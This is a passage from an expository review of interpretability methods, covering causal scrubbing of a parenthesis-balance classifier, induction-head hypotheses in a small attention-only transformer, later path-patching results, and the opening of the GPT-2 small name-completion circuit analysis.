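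The scrubbed model had a loss of 0.52, meaning 88% of the loss was recovered. Most of the damage was on balanced strings, where the loss was 1.31, compared with 0.25 on unbalanced ones. The swap of `)(()` into head 2.0 may explain this, because that head responds to the closing parenthesis at the start and pushes towards "unbalanced" even though the string passes the count test.

Experiment 1b replaced the plain count test with the extended one. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 can no longer receive strings like `)(()` when the reference is balanced, which should lower the loss if the heads check the first parenthesis. They can now receive such strings when the reference is unbalanced, which should raise the loss if they don't make that check. The loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65 on balanced strings and from 0.25 to 0.18 on unbalanced ones. The overall score rose to 93%, the highest in the series.

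The comparison shows that the extended test describes the heads better, but the researchers could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing. The two versions of the count test disagree only on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and start with a closing one. If each of 40 parentheses were chosen by a coin flip, about 6% of strings would be of this kind. Chan and colleagues concluded that causal scrubbing does not clearly reveal when a hypothesis names a feature that correlates strongly with the true one, and they expected all their claims to miss some details of this sort. To find such errors, they suggest running pairs of experiments that differ only in whether one component receives replacements, to see which replacements harm performance most.

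Later experiments show that networks can perform well using different rules when those rules agree on the training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In the training data, every balanced string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a properly nested order, and every other string had unequal numbers, so a network could succeed by counting alone. All of the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on this kind of data. When tested on strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, such as `))((())(`, some networks accepted them and some rejected them. A small group, all with one layer, judged these strings by the first parenthesis alone, though they did not use this rule on familiar strings.

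Both rules sort this training set into the same groups, so causal scrubbing could not distinguish them there. Redwood Research could distinguish the two versions of the count test only because its dataset contained some strings for which they give different results.

### Where the count comes from

The hypothesis in experiment 1b specifies what information heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry, but not how they get it. Experiment 2a added the claim that both heads depend on head 0.0's output at position 1 and on whether the first parenthesis is an opening one.

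The more specific hypothesis permits many more swaps. If the reference string for head 1.0 is `()()`, the head can now receive head 0.0's output from any string that passes the extended count test, such as `())(`. It can receive the information about the first parenthesis from any string that starts with an opening one, even `((((`. Its other inputs come from a random string. Head 2.0's inputs are replaced in the same way, using a fresh set of strings. The score fell from 93% to 88% because some of these swaps disturbed something the heads use.

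To check that head 0.0 mattered in these paths, the researchers also replaced its output there with its output on a random string. According to the hypothesis, the count comes from head 0.0, so this should have destroyed the count. The score was still 84%. Chan and colleagues call this significantly lower than 88% and treat it as evidence that the head matters, but 4 points is a small difference for a component that is supposed to supply one of the network's two tests.

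One probable reason is that the horizon test alone is enough to reject most unbalanced random strings, since only one in eight strings of 40 coin flips passes it. Experiment 2a did nothing further to head 2.1, which still received a whole string with the right horizon result. The count decides the answer only for strings that pass the horizon test but have too many closing parentheses, like `()))`. Most of the 88% is therefore weak evidence about head 0.0, and a score has to be compared with that of a control like this one before it counts as support for a particular claim.

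A small effect on random strings doesn't prove that a component is minor, either. When Li and colleagues forced every head in their networks to attend equally to all earlier positions, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. But the same change had large effects on strings that separate counting from nesting. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may have redundant mechanisms that compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere.

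Experiment 2b tested the formula for head 0.0's output by resampling the residual, the part of the output that the formula leaves out. The loss hardly changed (0.53 compared with 0.55), so the residual made no measurable difference in these paths.

That result supports the claim that head 0.0 represents the share along a single line. It adds no evidence that head 0.0 computes the right share on each string, because an error there would already have lowered the score in experiment 2a, which permits the same swaps between strings that agree on the extended count test.

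### One bad position among forty

Experiment 3 tested how head 2.1 runs the horizon test, leaving aside the details of the count test. According to the account, the MLPs first compute the result at each position, and the head only has to detect whether any position failed. In practice, it attends mainly to the failed positions.

Such an attention pattern does not show how a head affects the answer. Li and colleagues found two kinds of heads in their networks that tracked where a string breaks the nesting rule. Networks with either kind were more likely to follow the rule on unfamiliar strings. But when the researchers flattened the attention, networks with the first kind got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, while networks with the second kind got better, so the second kind had been working against the rule its attention pattern seemed to implement.

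Experiment 3a tested the claim about head 2.1 by drawing the head's input at each position from a different string. If the horizon test holds at position 7 of the reference, the input at that position can come from any string long enough to have a parenthesis there, provided the test also holds there. A long reference therefore needs up to 40 strings for head 2.1 alone.

The researchers had to add one exception. Head 2.1's input at the marker after the last parenthesis carries some information about whether that parenthesis is an opening one. They found this by replacing one position at a time and looking for a pattern in the strings that caused a high loss. They then required the replacement for the marker to come from a string with the same last parenthesis, which lowered the loss by about two standard errors.

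The score still fell to 77%. The scrubbed model was strongly biased towards predicting "unbalanced", with a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings. These make up about 26% of the data, so they account for nearly all of the overall loss of 0.97.

Evidence of imbalance at a single position is enough to change head 2.1's output, and such evidence sometimes appears at a position where the horizon test holds. Suppose this happens with 2% of the replacement strings at each position. A test that drew one string for the whole input would rarely detect it. With 40 separate draws, the chance that at least one contains misleading evidence is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. A hypothesis can therefore be nearly right at every position and still score badly when the test makes all the swaps together. The low score is fair, since the hypothesis claims that all 40 swaps are harmless at once, but it is a poor measure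 of how wrong the description is at any one position.

### Adjusting the share

The misleading evidence came partly from an idealised picture of head 0.0. The account assumed that it attends only to the current position and those after it, but it also puts some weight on earlier positions. If b is the total weight on earlier positions, the share it computes is closer to

adjusted share = b × (share before this position) + (1 − b) × (share from this position on)

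In `((()`, the string from position 3 to the end is `()`, so the ordinary share at position 3 is 0.5 and the horizon test holds. Both earlier parentheses are opening ones, so the share before position 3 is 1. If head 0.0 put 20% of its weight on them, the adjusted share would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is over the limit. Experiment 3a could therefore use this position in place of one that passes, even though head 2.1 would receive a sign of imbalance there.

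Adjusted shares can also be lower than ordinary ones. In a string with many closing parentheses and an opening one at the end, the last position fails the ordinary horizon test because its share is 1. Head 0.0 spreads most of its attention over the earlier closing parentheses, so its output there doesn't clearly show the failure, and head 2.1 often misses it. The network still gets the answer right because head 2.0 detects the unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. These strings would explain at least some of the points in the attribution plot where head 2.1 wrongly favoured "balanced".

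The revised hypothesis still classifies every string correctly. If a string passes the count test, its overall share is 0.5. This overall share is the average of the share before a position and the share from that position on, weighted by the lengths of the two parts. The researchers found that b is always smaller than the weight on the earlier part, so the adjusted share gives more weight to the later part than the overall share does. The adjusted share is therefore above 0.5 exactly when the share from that position on is above 0.5, which is when the ordinary horizon test fails. The two versions of the test can only disagree on strings that fail the count test, and those are unbalanced anyway.

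Experiment 3b used the adjusted share and recovered 84%, up from 77%. The improvement came from balanced strings, as the explanation predicts. When the researchers made the same adjustment in experiment 1b, where head 2.1 receives one whole string, the loss did not change significantly (0.30 to 0.33). Few strings in the dataset fail the horizon test and pass the extended count test, so the choice of version seldom affected the result there. The flaw appeared only when the hypothesis was specific enough to allow a separate draw for each position.

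### Two scores that rose for the wrong reason

A more specific hypothesis should normally recover less of the loss. Experiments 3c and 3d broke this pattern.

The input to head 2.1 at each position is the sum of five terms: the embedding and the attention and MLP outputs of each of the first two layers. Experiment 3a took the whole sum from one string. Experiment 3d took the three important terms (the first layer's attention output and both MLP outputs) from one string that agreed on the horizon test at that position, and the other two terms from a random string. Experiment 3c took each important term from a separate matching string and the other two terms from a random one. The loss recovered rose from 77% with one string to 81% with two and 84% with four.

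The researchers traced the rise to an averaging effect. Suppose head 2.1 outputs "unbalanced" if the evidence of imbalance at any position reaches 3. At a given position, one string in ten has 1 unit of evidence in each of the four parts of the sum, and the others have none. If the whole sum comes from one string, the evidence reaches 3 in 10% of draws. If each part comes from a separate string, at least three of the four strings must have the evidence, which happens in about 0.4% of draws. Over 40 positions, the chance of a false alarm falls from about 99% to about 14%. Splitting the sum dilutes the evidence that exposed the hypothesis's flaw but doesn't make the hypothesis any better.

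Chan and colleagues rejected both improvements. A hypothesis that allows the parts to come from different strings also allows them to come from the same string, and a critic allowed to require the same string would bring the score back to the 77% of experiment 3a. Causal scrubbing samples the parts separately wherever the hypothesis allows it, which here was more lenient than using the same string.

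How the researchers sample unimportant terms matters here too. When they reran experiment 3d with the second layer's attention output taken from a single random string for all positions, the loss got worse. With this version alone, they could not have separated the effect of splitting the sum from the effect of sharing one string across positions. The choice made very little difference in the other experiments.

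Experiments 3b and 3c ended with almost identical losses, 0.68 and 0.69, but the researchers accepted only the improvement in 3b, because they had corrected an error in their description of head 0.0. They rejected the one in 3c because the description had not become more accurate.

### Everything at once

Experiment 4 combined 2b's claims about the count test with 3b's claims about the horizon test. It was the most complete hypothesis of the series and had the lowest score, 72%. Its loss of 1.22 was higher than that of a constant guess.

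The researchers observed that the losses of the two parts roughly add up to the loss of the whole:

0.53 (experiment 2b) + 0.68 (experiment 3b) = 1.21

Adding the two losses counts the 0.30 loss of experiment 1b twice, because both experiments build on 1b. Compared with 1b, the claims about the count test added 0.23 and the claims about the horizon test added 0.38. If these increases were independent, the combined loss would have been 0.30 + 0.23 + 0.38 = 0.91. The actual loss was 0.31 higher, a gap about three times its sampling error, which suggests that the two sets of errors are not separate.

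The extra loss probably comes from the network's confidence. Suppose the right answer's logit is 11 higher than the wrong answer's, and each set of errors reduces that margin by 7 on some string. One set alone leaves a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.02. Both sets together put the wrong answer ahead by 3, and the loss is 3.05. Errors that barely raise the loss separately can raise it a lot together, so testing the parts of an explanation one at a time may make the whole look better than it is.

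### Paths the hypothesis left out

Chan and colleagues suspected that some of the missing performance came from head 1.1, which their hypothesis treats as unimportant. They had early evidence that this head detects some failures of the horizon test and writes the information to position 1. Head 2.0 reads from position 1, so it would then push towards "unbalanced" for a reason unrelated to counting. Head 1.0 couldn't use this information because it runs in parallel with head 1.1, in the same layer.

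This path would help explain why, in the attribution plot, head 2.0 pushed toward "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that fail only the horizon test. It would also explain part of the fall from 93% to 88% in experiment 2a, where head 1.1's contribution to head 2.0 comes from a random string. Most random strings are unbalanced, so head 2.0 may receive a horizon-failure signal from an unrelated string even when the reference is balanced.

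The hypothesis also lacked detail, most of all in its explanation of head 2.1's input, which gives the answer that each position should carry but not how the MLPs compute it. The researchers thought they could test claims about individual neurons there, and about how head 0.0 computes its shares, but they had done neither. They could also have made the account more accurate by estimating head 0.0's attention separately at each position instead of using a single weight for everything earlier. That would have brought the hypothesis closer to the network's imperfect heuristics and might have helped predict which strings it would misclassify, but it would have made the explanation harder to follow.

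## Induction heads: from 35% to about 90%

Redwood Research also tested causal scrubbing on induction heads, the best-known circuit in the field. The parenthesis checker had a single task, but this test used a language model, in which induction is one behaviour among many.

### The standard account

In the standard account of induction, a previous-token head in layer 0 records at the "ley" of "Dursley" that the preceding token was "urs". When "urs" appears again, an induction head in layer 1 uses that record to attend to "ley" and copy it to the output.

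Redwood Research looked for induction heads in a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. Attention patterns on the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley" suggested that heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads. Both attended from a repeated token to the token that had followed its previous occurrence. When the current token had not appeared before, they often attended to the first token of the sequence. In layer 0, head 0.0 usually attended to the previous token. It sometimes attended to the current token instead when that token was "to", and it put substantial weight on the beginning-of-text marker when the current token was "Barcelona".

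### What 0% and 100% mean here

The researchers ran the model on web text held back from training, in sequences of 300 tokens. They scored only the predictions that followed certain tokens, those after which induction tends to help. To choose these tokens, they compared two simple predictors. One uses bigram statistics, which record how often token B follows token A in general. The other starts from that probability, p, and adjusts it for what has happened earlier in the same text, where A has occurred m times with B after it and n times with something else. For a constant β it computes

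log-odds of B = ln(p / (1 − p)) + β × (m − n)

If "ley" follows "urs" 10% of the time and β is 1, two earlier cases of "ursley" raise the probability to 45%. Two earlier cases of "urs" followed by something else lower it to 1.5%. A token went on the list if the second predictor's average loss after it was lower by at least a small margin. The choice depended only on token A, so the listed tokens also appear in places where induction gives the wrong answer. When the researchers scored the model on all tokens instead, the hypotheses recovered less.

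On the selected predictions, the intact model's loss was 0.160. When the researchers replaced the outputs of heads 1.5 and 1.6 with their outputs on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. Every percentage in these experiments is a share of that 0.053 gap. At 0%, the two induction heads contribute nothing specific to the text, but the other fourteen heads work normally. This baseline is much harder to beat than the shuffled labels behind the parenthesis checker's scores. (Both losses are surprisingly low for such a small language model, possibly because the average counts unselected positions as zero. That would shrink every loss by the same factor and leave the percentages unchanged.)

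The hypotheses are simpler than those for the parenthesis checker. With one late exception, they specify only which paths carry information to the induction heads, not features such as "passes the count test". Scrubbing then amounts to a resampling ablation of all the other paths. For each example, the researchers drew one unrelated text and used it for every replacement in every experiment, so that different draws would not cause differences between scores.

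### Three claims and a score of 35%

In the standard account, the induction heads' values and queries come directly from the token embeddings, and their keys come only from head 0.0's record of the previous token.

To test the claim about values, the researchers kept the real embeddings but replaced the layer 0 outputs that feed the values with outputs from the unrelated text. This recovered 90% of the gap. The same replacement in the queries recovered only 51%.

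The claim about keys needed a more elaborate test. Replacing everything except head 0.0 would show that the induction heads rely on that head, but not that it acts as a previous-token head. The researchers therefore took the head's attention pattern from the unrelated text, so the pattern could not depend on the real text, and let real information through only from the previous position. This recovered 79%.

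With all the replacements made at once, the model recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The largest error was in the queries, which are the simplest part of the mechanism in the standard account.

The combined score is close to the product of the separate scores, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. The product is also within about a percentage point of the combined score for all five refinements described below. One would expect this if each replacement weakened the remaining induction signal by some fraction. Because the scores roughly multiply, one bad input limits the total, and the simple account would have recovered only 51% even with perfect keys and values.

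The low score did not surprise the researchers. They had also described the experiment to some of Olsson's co-authors on the 2022 induction heads paper and asked them to guess the result, and the guesses were in roughly the right range. These specialists evidently knew that the account was simplified, though no one had published a measure of how much it left out.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives the simple account, describing the two kinds of heads as forming a circuit sufficient for induction in the small two-layer model. Two heads wired in this way can perform induction, but heads 1.5 and 1.6 lose most of their value to the model when they receive only the inputs that the design requires.

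### Five refinements

The researchers then revised the account five times, using the score as a guide:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Adds the average attention of layer 0 | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Adds the last three tokens to queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leaves heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 unscrubbed in queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
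| 4. Like 2, but treats 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as attending only to the current token in queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Like 4, but sorts tokens into "typical" and "atypical" for head 0.0 | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Many layer 0 heads put much of their attention, on average, on the current token. A head that puts 40% of its attention there always adds a transformed copy of that token to the residual stream at 40% strength. The induction heads learned to read a residual stream that contains these copies, so they can use both the copies and the plain embedding. The simple account treats the copies as irrelevant, so in the test of the queries the induction head received the embedding of "urs" together with transformed copies of tokens from another text.

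The first refinement lets the induction heads use every layer 0 head, but only through its usual attention. In the scrubbed model, queries and values use the real token at the current position, keys use the real token at the previous position, and all attention weights come from the unrelated text. The combined score rose to 62%, with the largest gain in the queries.

Part of the gain in the keys came from including other heads that attend to the previous token, a job the simple account gives to head 0.0 alone. Trained networks can split this job among several heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) found three previous-token heads that together supplied several induction heads in small attention-only transformers trained on a different task. The induction heads were also redundant, since the strongest reached about 98% accuracy by itself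 and the others together did as well without it.

Later work gives some support to the idea that only average attention matters. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranked attention heads by how far their behaviour departs from what token types and corpus averages predict. Three induction heads were among the twenty that departed most, so their behaviour depends on the particular text. The previous-token heads that feed them ranked near the bottom, which means they apply nearly the same rule everywhere.

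**The last three tokens.** The hypothesis still left out some of the information in the queries and keys, possibly about longer matches. At the second "urs" in the Dursley example, the current token and the "D" before it both match earlier tokens. A head that uses both matches can tell a second "Dursley" from another word that contains "urs". The researchers also suspected that induction might be more likely for some attended tokens than others.

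The second refinement therefore gives queries and keys at each position the current token and the two before it. The combined score rose to 76%. The researchers tried other combinations of positions, and these three were the smallest set that captured nearly all of the effect.

Some layer 0 heads attend to copies of the current token, a behavior that averages can't represent. On a text that mentioned "Democratic" several times, head 0.2 attended from the last mention to all of them. Head 0.5 behaves the same way, and head 0.1 does to some extent.

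In this model, position information enters the queries and keys but never the residual stream, so a layer 0 head reads exactly the same vector from every copy of a token. If head 0.2 puts a third of its weight on each of three copies, its output is

1/3 × v + 1/3 × v + 1/3 × v = v

A head that attends only to the current token and its copies produces the same output, v, as if it attended only to the current token. But the copies are in different places in every text, so an attention pattern taken from an unrelated text might put only 30% of its weight on the current position and the rest on positions that hold other tokens. The scrubbed model then receives 0.3 × v where the real model always receives v, so the test weakens a signal that is actually constant.

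Head 0.0 caused a similar problem because it doesn't always attend to the previous token. The third refinement runs all four heads in the queries and keys without replacements. It recovered 91%, the highest combined score of the series, but it exempted half of the layer 0 heads from the test on those paths. The researchers were happy with the score but not with how little the hypothesis claimed.

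**Treating copies as the current token.** The fourth refinement brings back a claim about the self-attending heads. It rewrites the output of each one as a sum:

head's output = output if it attended only to the current token + the rest

The hypothesis is that only the first term matters, so the scrubbed model takes the second from the unrelated text. The researchers tested their formula for head 0.0 in the parenthesis checker the same way. The substitution applies only to the queries, and everything else reverts to the second refinement. The queries recovered 97%, one point less than when the heads ran freely, so these heads supply little more than a copy of the current token. The combined score was 86%.

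Most of the performance still unexplained came from the keys, at 91%. The previous-token head, 0.0, does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, and the head attends from "ve" past both to "I". On full stops, it often attends more than usual to the full stop itself.

The fifth refinement uses a crude rule to label each position typical or atypical. A position is atypical if the previous token is "a", "an" or part of a curly quotation mark or apostrophe, or if the current token is a full stop or "to". Head 0.0's attention at a position may now come from any text in which that position has the same label. This is the only hypothesis in the series that swaps activations according to a feature. The score for the keys rose from 91% to 94%, and the combined score rose from 86% to 89%.

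The researchers called the rule clearly somewhat wrong but kept it for simplicity. It covers only some of the cases in which the head behaves unusually, and it groups together cases that differ. For example, the head attends two tokens back after "a" but not on a full stop, yet the rule lets these positions swap attention patterns.

### Score against specificity

Four of the five refinements raised the score by permitting fewer replacements. The fifth, the rewrite of the self-attending heads, permitted more and lowered the score by five points. The score alone is therefore not enough to rank these hypotheses, and the increase from 76% to 91% is less impressive than it looks.

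The 89% hypothesis is more informative than the 91% one, and the added information is worth the two-point drop. The 91% hypothesis would get the same score whatever heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 were doing in the queries and keys. The 89% hypothesis makes a claim about each of them, and any of its claims could have lowered the score. It also limits queries and keys to three neighbouring tokens out of as many as 300.

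Even the best hypothesis specifies only where the induction heads get their information, not how a query built from three tokens is compared with a key built from three others, or how much each match counts. The researchers said from the start that they would not reach a fully specific or fully understandable account, and they thought these heads probably did other things besides induction.

### A stricter measure

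Four months later, a partly overlapping Redwood Research group returned to the same question with a simpler method, path patching. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) described it as a special case of causal scrubbing. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter but makes no claims about features, and the test feeds a single unrelated input to all the other paths. The group applied path patching to a two-layer model of the same design, again with head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads.

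They changed the scoring to include every token, not only those after which induction tends to help, and to average the absolute change in loss across tokens, so that improvements could not offset damage. For example, if a replacement raises the loss by 0.5 nats on one token and lowers it by 0.3 on another, the average loss rises by 0.1, but the average absolute change is 0.4.

This happens in real text. One of their examples mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the original model uses induction to predict "Folk". The next word is "Jazz", so a version with weaker induction makes a better prediction. Comparing average losses would count this in the hypothesis's favor, whereas the stricter measure counts it as an error.

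The simple account explained 28.2% on the new scale. Tested separately, the claims about values, queries and keys scored 64.1%, 48.7% and about 53%. When the researchers let the induction heads use transformed copies of the relevant token from all the layer 0 heads, the combined score rose to 48.6%. The value score rose to 86.2% and the query score to 72.6%, but the key score rose only from about 53% to 55.8%, which suggested that the keys carried information from further back. Allowing a window of three tokens in the queries and keys raised the combined score to 55.2%, and three was again the shortest window that worked well.

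The pattern matches the 2022 experiments, but the scores are much lower. Both the tokens and the measure changed, so we can't tell from comparing 28.2% with 35% whether one account is better than the other.

To find what was still missing, the researchers coloured each token of a text by how much the replacements had changed its loss. The scrubbed model often did worse on tokens such as "Bat" (the start of "Batiste") and "Newport" when they had already appeared in the text, even where no preceding token cued a repeat. The researchers proposed that head 1.5 also does what they called parroting, in which it attends to earlier tokens in proportion to how likely each one is to be repeated, whatever the current token is, and copies them.

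They checked this on two subsets of the text. The three-token hypothesis left about a quarter of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, with an average error of 0.219 nats against 0.907 for a baseline that ignored the induction heads. It left more than half unexplained on tokens where copying any earlier token helps, with an error of 0.777 against a baseline of 1.444.

For parroting, head 1.5's key must carry information about the attended token. Adding the paths that supply this information raised the score from 55.2% to 73.5%. The 2022 hypotheses had included it from the second refinement onwards, because their three-token window began at the attended token, but they did not specify what the head used it for. Some of the 2022 score for "induction heads" may therefore have come from something other than induction.

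### Longer matches count for more

The three-token window showed that the heads use more than one preceding token, but not how they combine them. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked this out for sequences in which the next token depends on the last few. They constructed a two-layer circuit in which each head in the first layer copies a token from a fixed distance back. A single head in the second layer then compares the recent past with every earlier point in the text. For a context of two tokens, the score of an earlier point is

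score = β₁ × (1 if the most recent token matches) + β₂ × (1 if the token before it matches)

Softmax makes the attention proportional to e raised to this score, so each additional match multiplies the weight. If both β's are 3, a full match has a weight of 403, a single match 20 and no match 1. In a text with one full match, five single matches and a hundred points that match nothing, the full match gets 67% of the attention, the single matches 17% between them and the rest 17%. The head's prediction is a blend of what followed each of these points, dominated by the best match. At very large β it would use only full matches, which would make predictions unreliable when full matches are rare.

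D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on sequences over five symbols and found the same two-stage mechanism, including in a standard model with an MLP. The models learned to give the most recent token in a context more weight than the older one when trained on data in which contexts with the same most recent token tend to have similar continuations.

Their circuit also gives a reason for a head to attend to the start of a text. A marker there is a fixed target that doesn't depend on the context. Attending to it mixes some uniform probability into the prediction, much like adding a small constant to every count in statistics. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 may have been doing something similar when they attended to the first token because there was no match, though Redwood Research did not test this.

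Matching several tokens also helps models that read in both directions. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, studied attention-only diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. A repeated passage raised the log probability of the right token by 0.03 nats with no matching neighbours around the hidden token, 2.28 with one on each side and 4.29 with two on each side. Longer matches added very little. The heads that read the immediate neighbours contributed the most. Removing one of them reduced the gain by about 2 nats, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 for a head that read two tokens away.

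A larger model trained on ordinary text also attends more strongly to tokens that follow longer matches. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels, comparing each head's attention on a position with its average attention at the same distance. Across all heads, a token that followed a one-token match received 1.71 times the average, compared with 3.80 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a match of three or more. Of the 107 heads that attended at least three times as much as average after a one-token match, 101 attended even more strongly after a longer one. The most extreme example, head 18.0, went from 20.7 times the average after a one-token match to 176.3 times after a two-token match.

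One token is often not enough to predict the next because common tokens have many successors. "New", for example, may precede "York" or "Jersey". *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on synthetic sequences and attributed their success to induction heads that adapt where they attend. Zeroing the output of all the induction heads reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

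### Matches that are not between tokens

In all of these accounts, a head matches identical tokens, but larger models complicate that picture. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had worked on interpretability at Redwood Research for six months, separates two often-confused definitions. The mechanistic definition, in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head, comes from toy models. The behavioural definition, a head that attends to what followed an earlier copy of the current token, applies to models of any size but doesn't explain how the head does this. According to the post, many people wrongly believed that researchers had worked out the mechanism in larger models.

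Oskin's measurements suggest that induction involves more than token matching. Sixteen heads in Mistral-7B were especially useful for predicting text from distant passages. Oskin compared where they attended with a rule that picks the earlier occurrence of the current token with the longest matching run of tokens before it. The heads and the rule agreed about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads attended to a different place and still predicted correctly. In roughly 80% of those cases, that place had no preceding token in common with the current text. After "to pay the", for example, the heads attended to "to tell the coach" from earlier in the same scene. Oskin didn't ablate these heads or measure how often such places occur among all the candidates, so this is evidence about where the heads attend, not about what the model depends on.

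*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* identifies two kinds of induction heads that work in parallel in four open models. Token induction heads copy text verbatim, one token at a time. Concept induction heads copy the meanings of whole words, which also makes them useful for translation.

To see what such heads match on, Anthropic researchers split the attention scores of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial language models, into contributions from pairs of features. Features are directions in a model's activations that a separate network finds and that researchers label by the texts on which they are active. An attention score is a product of the query and the key, so it can be written as a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature.

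Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this to a prompt that mentions an Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads responsible combined a general search for names with a specific search for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues then removed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names from the "Sally" position, but only from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

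When the aunt was called Mary Sue and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", the heads used at least two matches at once. "Mary" in the query matched "comes after Mary" in the key, much as in the standard account, and the feature for aunts' and uncles' names in the query matched the same feature in the key. Kamath and colleagues called even this a dramatic oversimplification, because they saw several other matches, including a general tendency to attend to names. Their experiment shows that, on that prompt, the model depended on the feature they removed, but it does not measure how much of the heads' behavior on ordinary text such matches explain.

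*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed heads in the same model. Induction heads in the early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely, pairing words in different languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". One head matched rhymes, so at the end of a line that finished with "gleam", it attended to the line break after an earlier "dream". Its query carried the vowel sound at the end of the line, and its key marked a line break that followed the same sound. The head then copied the line break as a literal induction head would, so only its attention was loose. This fits Redwood Research's result in the two-layer model, where the values were nearly right from the start and the queries and keys needed most of the repairs.

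An induction head can also draw on more sources of information in a model with MLPs than in an attention-only model. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced an induction circuit in a transformer that learns from context which state tends to follow which, and found that paths through the first MLP mattered as well as those in the standard account.

GPT-2 small also has MLPs, and its induction heads are part of the circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) split the weights of those heads into simpler components. On one prompt, the largest contributions to the attention came from a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow a name. Editing those components removed the induction pattern entirely.

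## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small: 87% by one test, 50% by another

The induction experiments used a small attention-only network, whereas GPT-2 small is a full language model with twelve layers, each containing twelve attention heads and an MLP. Researchers at Redwood Research traced how it chooses a name to finish a sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit they found, which kept 87% of the model's performance on that task. When Alexandre Variengien later applied causal scrubbing to the same circuit, it kept 50%.

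### Choosing between two names

In the indirect object identification task, a model given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. "John", the subject, appears twice. The researchers built their prompts from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects.

They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the other. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". It gave the right name a higher logit than the other on 99.3% of prompts, and the right name's average probability was 49%. The logit difference only compares the two names, so anything that raises both logits equally, such as a sign that some name should come next, cancels out.

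Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any that are repeated and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, which do this in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first one and record that the name has already appeared, and where. Induction heads supply the same information with the help of previous-token heads.
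2. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) at the end of the prompt read this record. They alter the queries of the heads in the next step so that those heads attend less to "John".
3. Three name-mover heads, also at the end, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.

The induction heads in this circuit supply a position to later heads, whereas in the standard account they predict a repeated token.

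To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, the researchers replaced their outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Some alterations changed which name was repeated, and others changed where it stood. The result was roughly

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if that piece of information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and "name" is 0 if the replacement prompt uses unrelated names. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

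Two other heads, called negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. The researchers added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit. They did not study the MLPs, which ran normally in all their experiments. However, the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

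### How the circuit scored 87%

To test the circuit, the researchers mean-ablated every attention head outside it, as well as the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit did not include them. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the original. A score of 0% would mean no preference between the two names.

They took the averages from prompts with three different names, such as one in which Mary and John go to the store and Anna gives someone a drink. An early draft averaged over ordinary prompts instead, which made removing the duplicate-token and induction heads seem to do little harm. Suppose a head outputs 1 when a name is repeated and 0 otherwise. Every ordinary prompt repeats a name, so the average is 1, and replacing the head's output with it changes nothing. With three different names, the average is 0, and the replacement removes the signal.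 This mistake helped inspire causal scrubbing.

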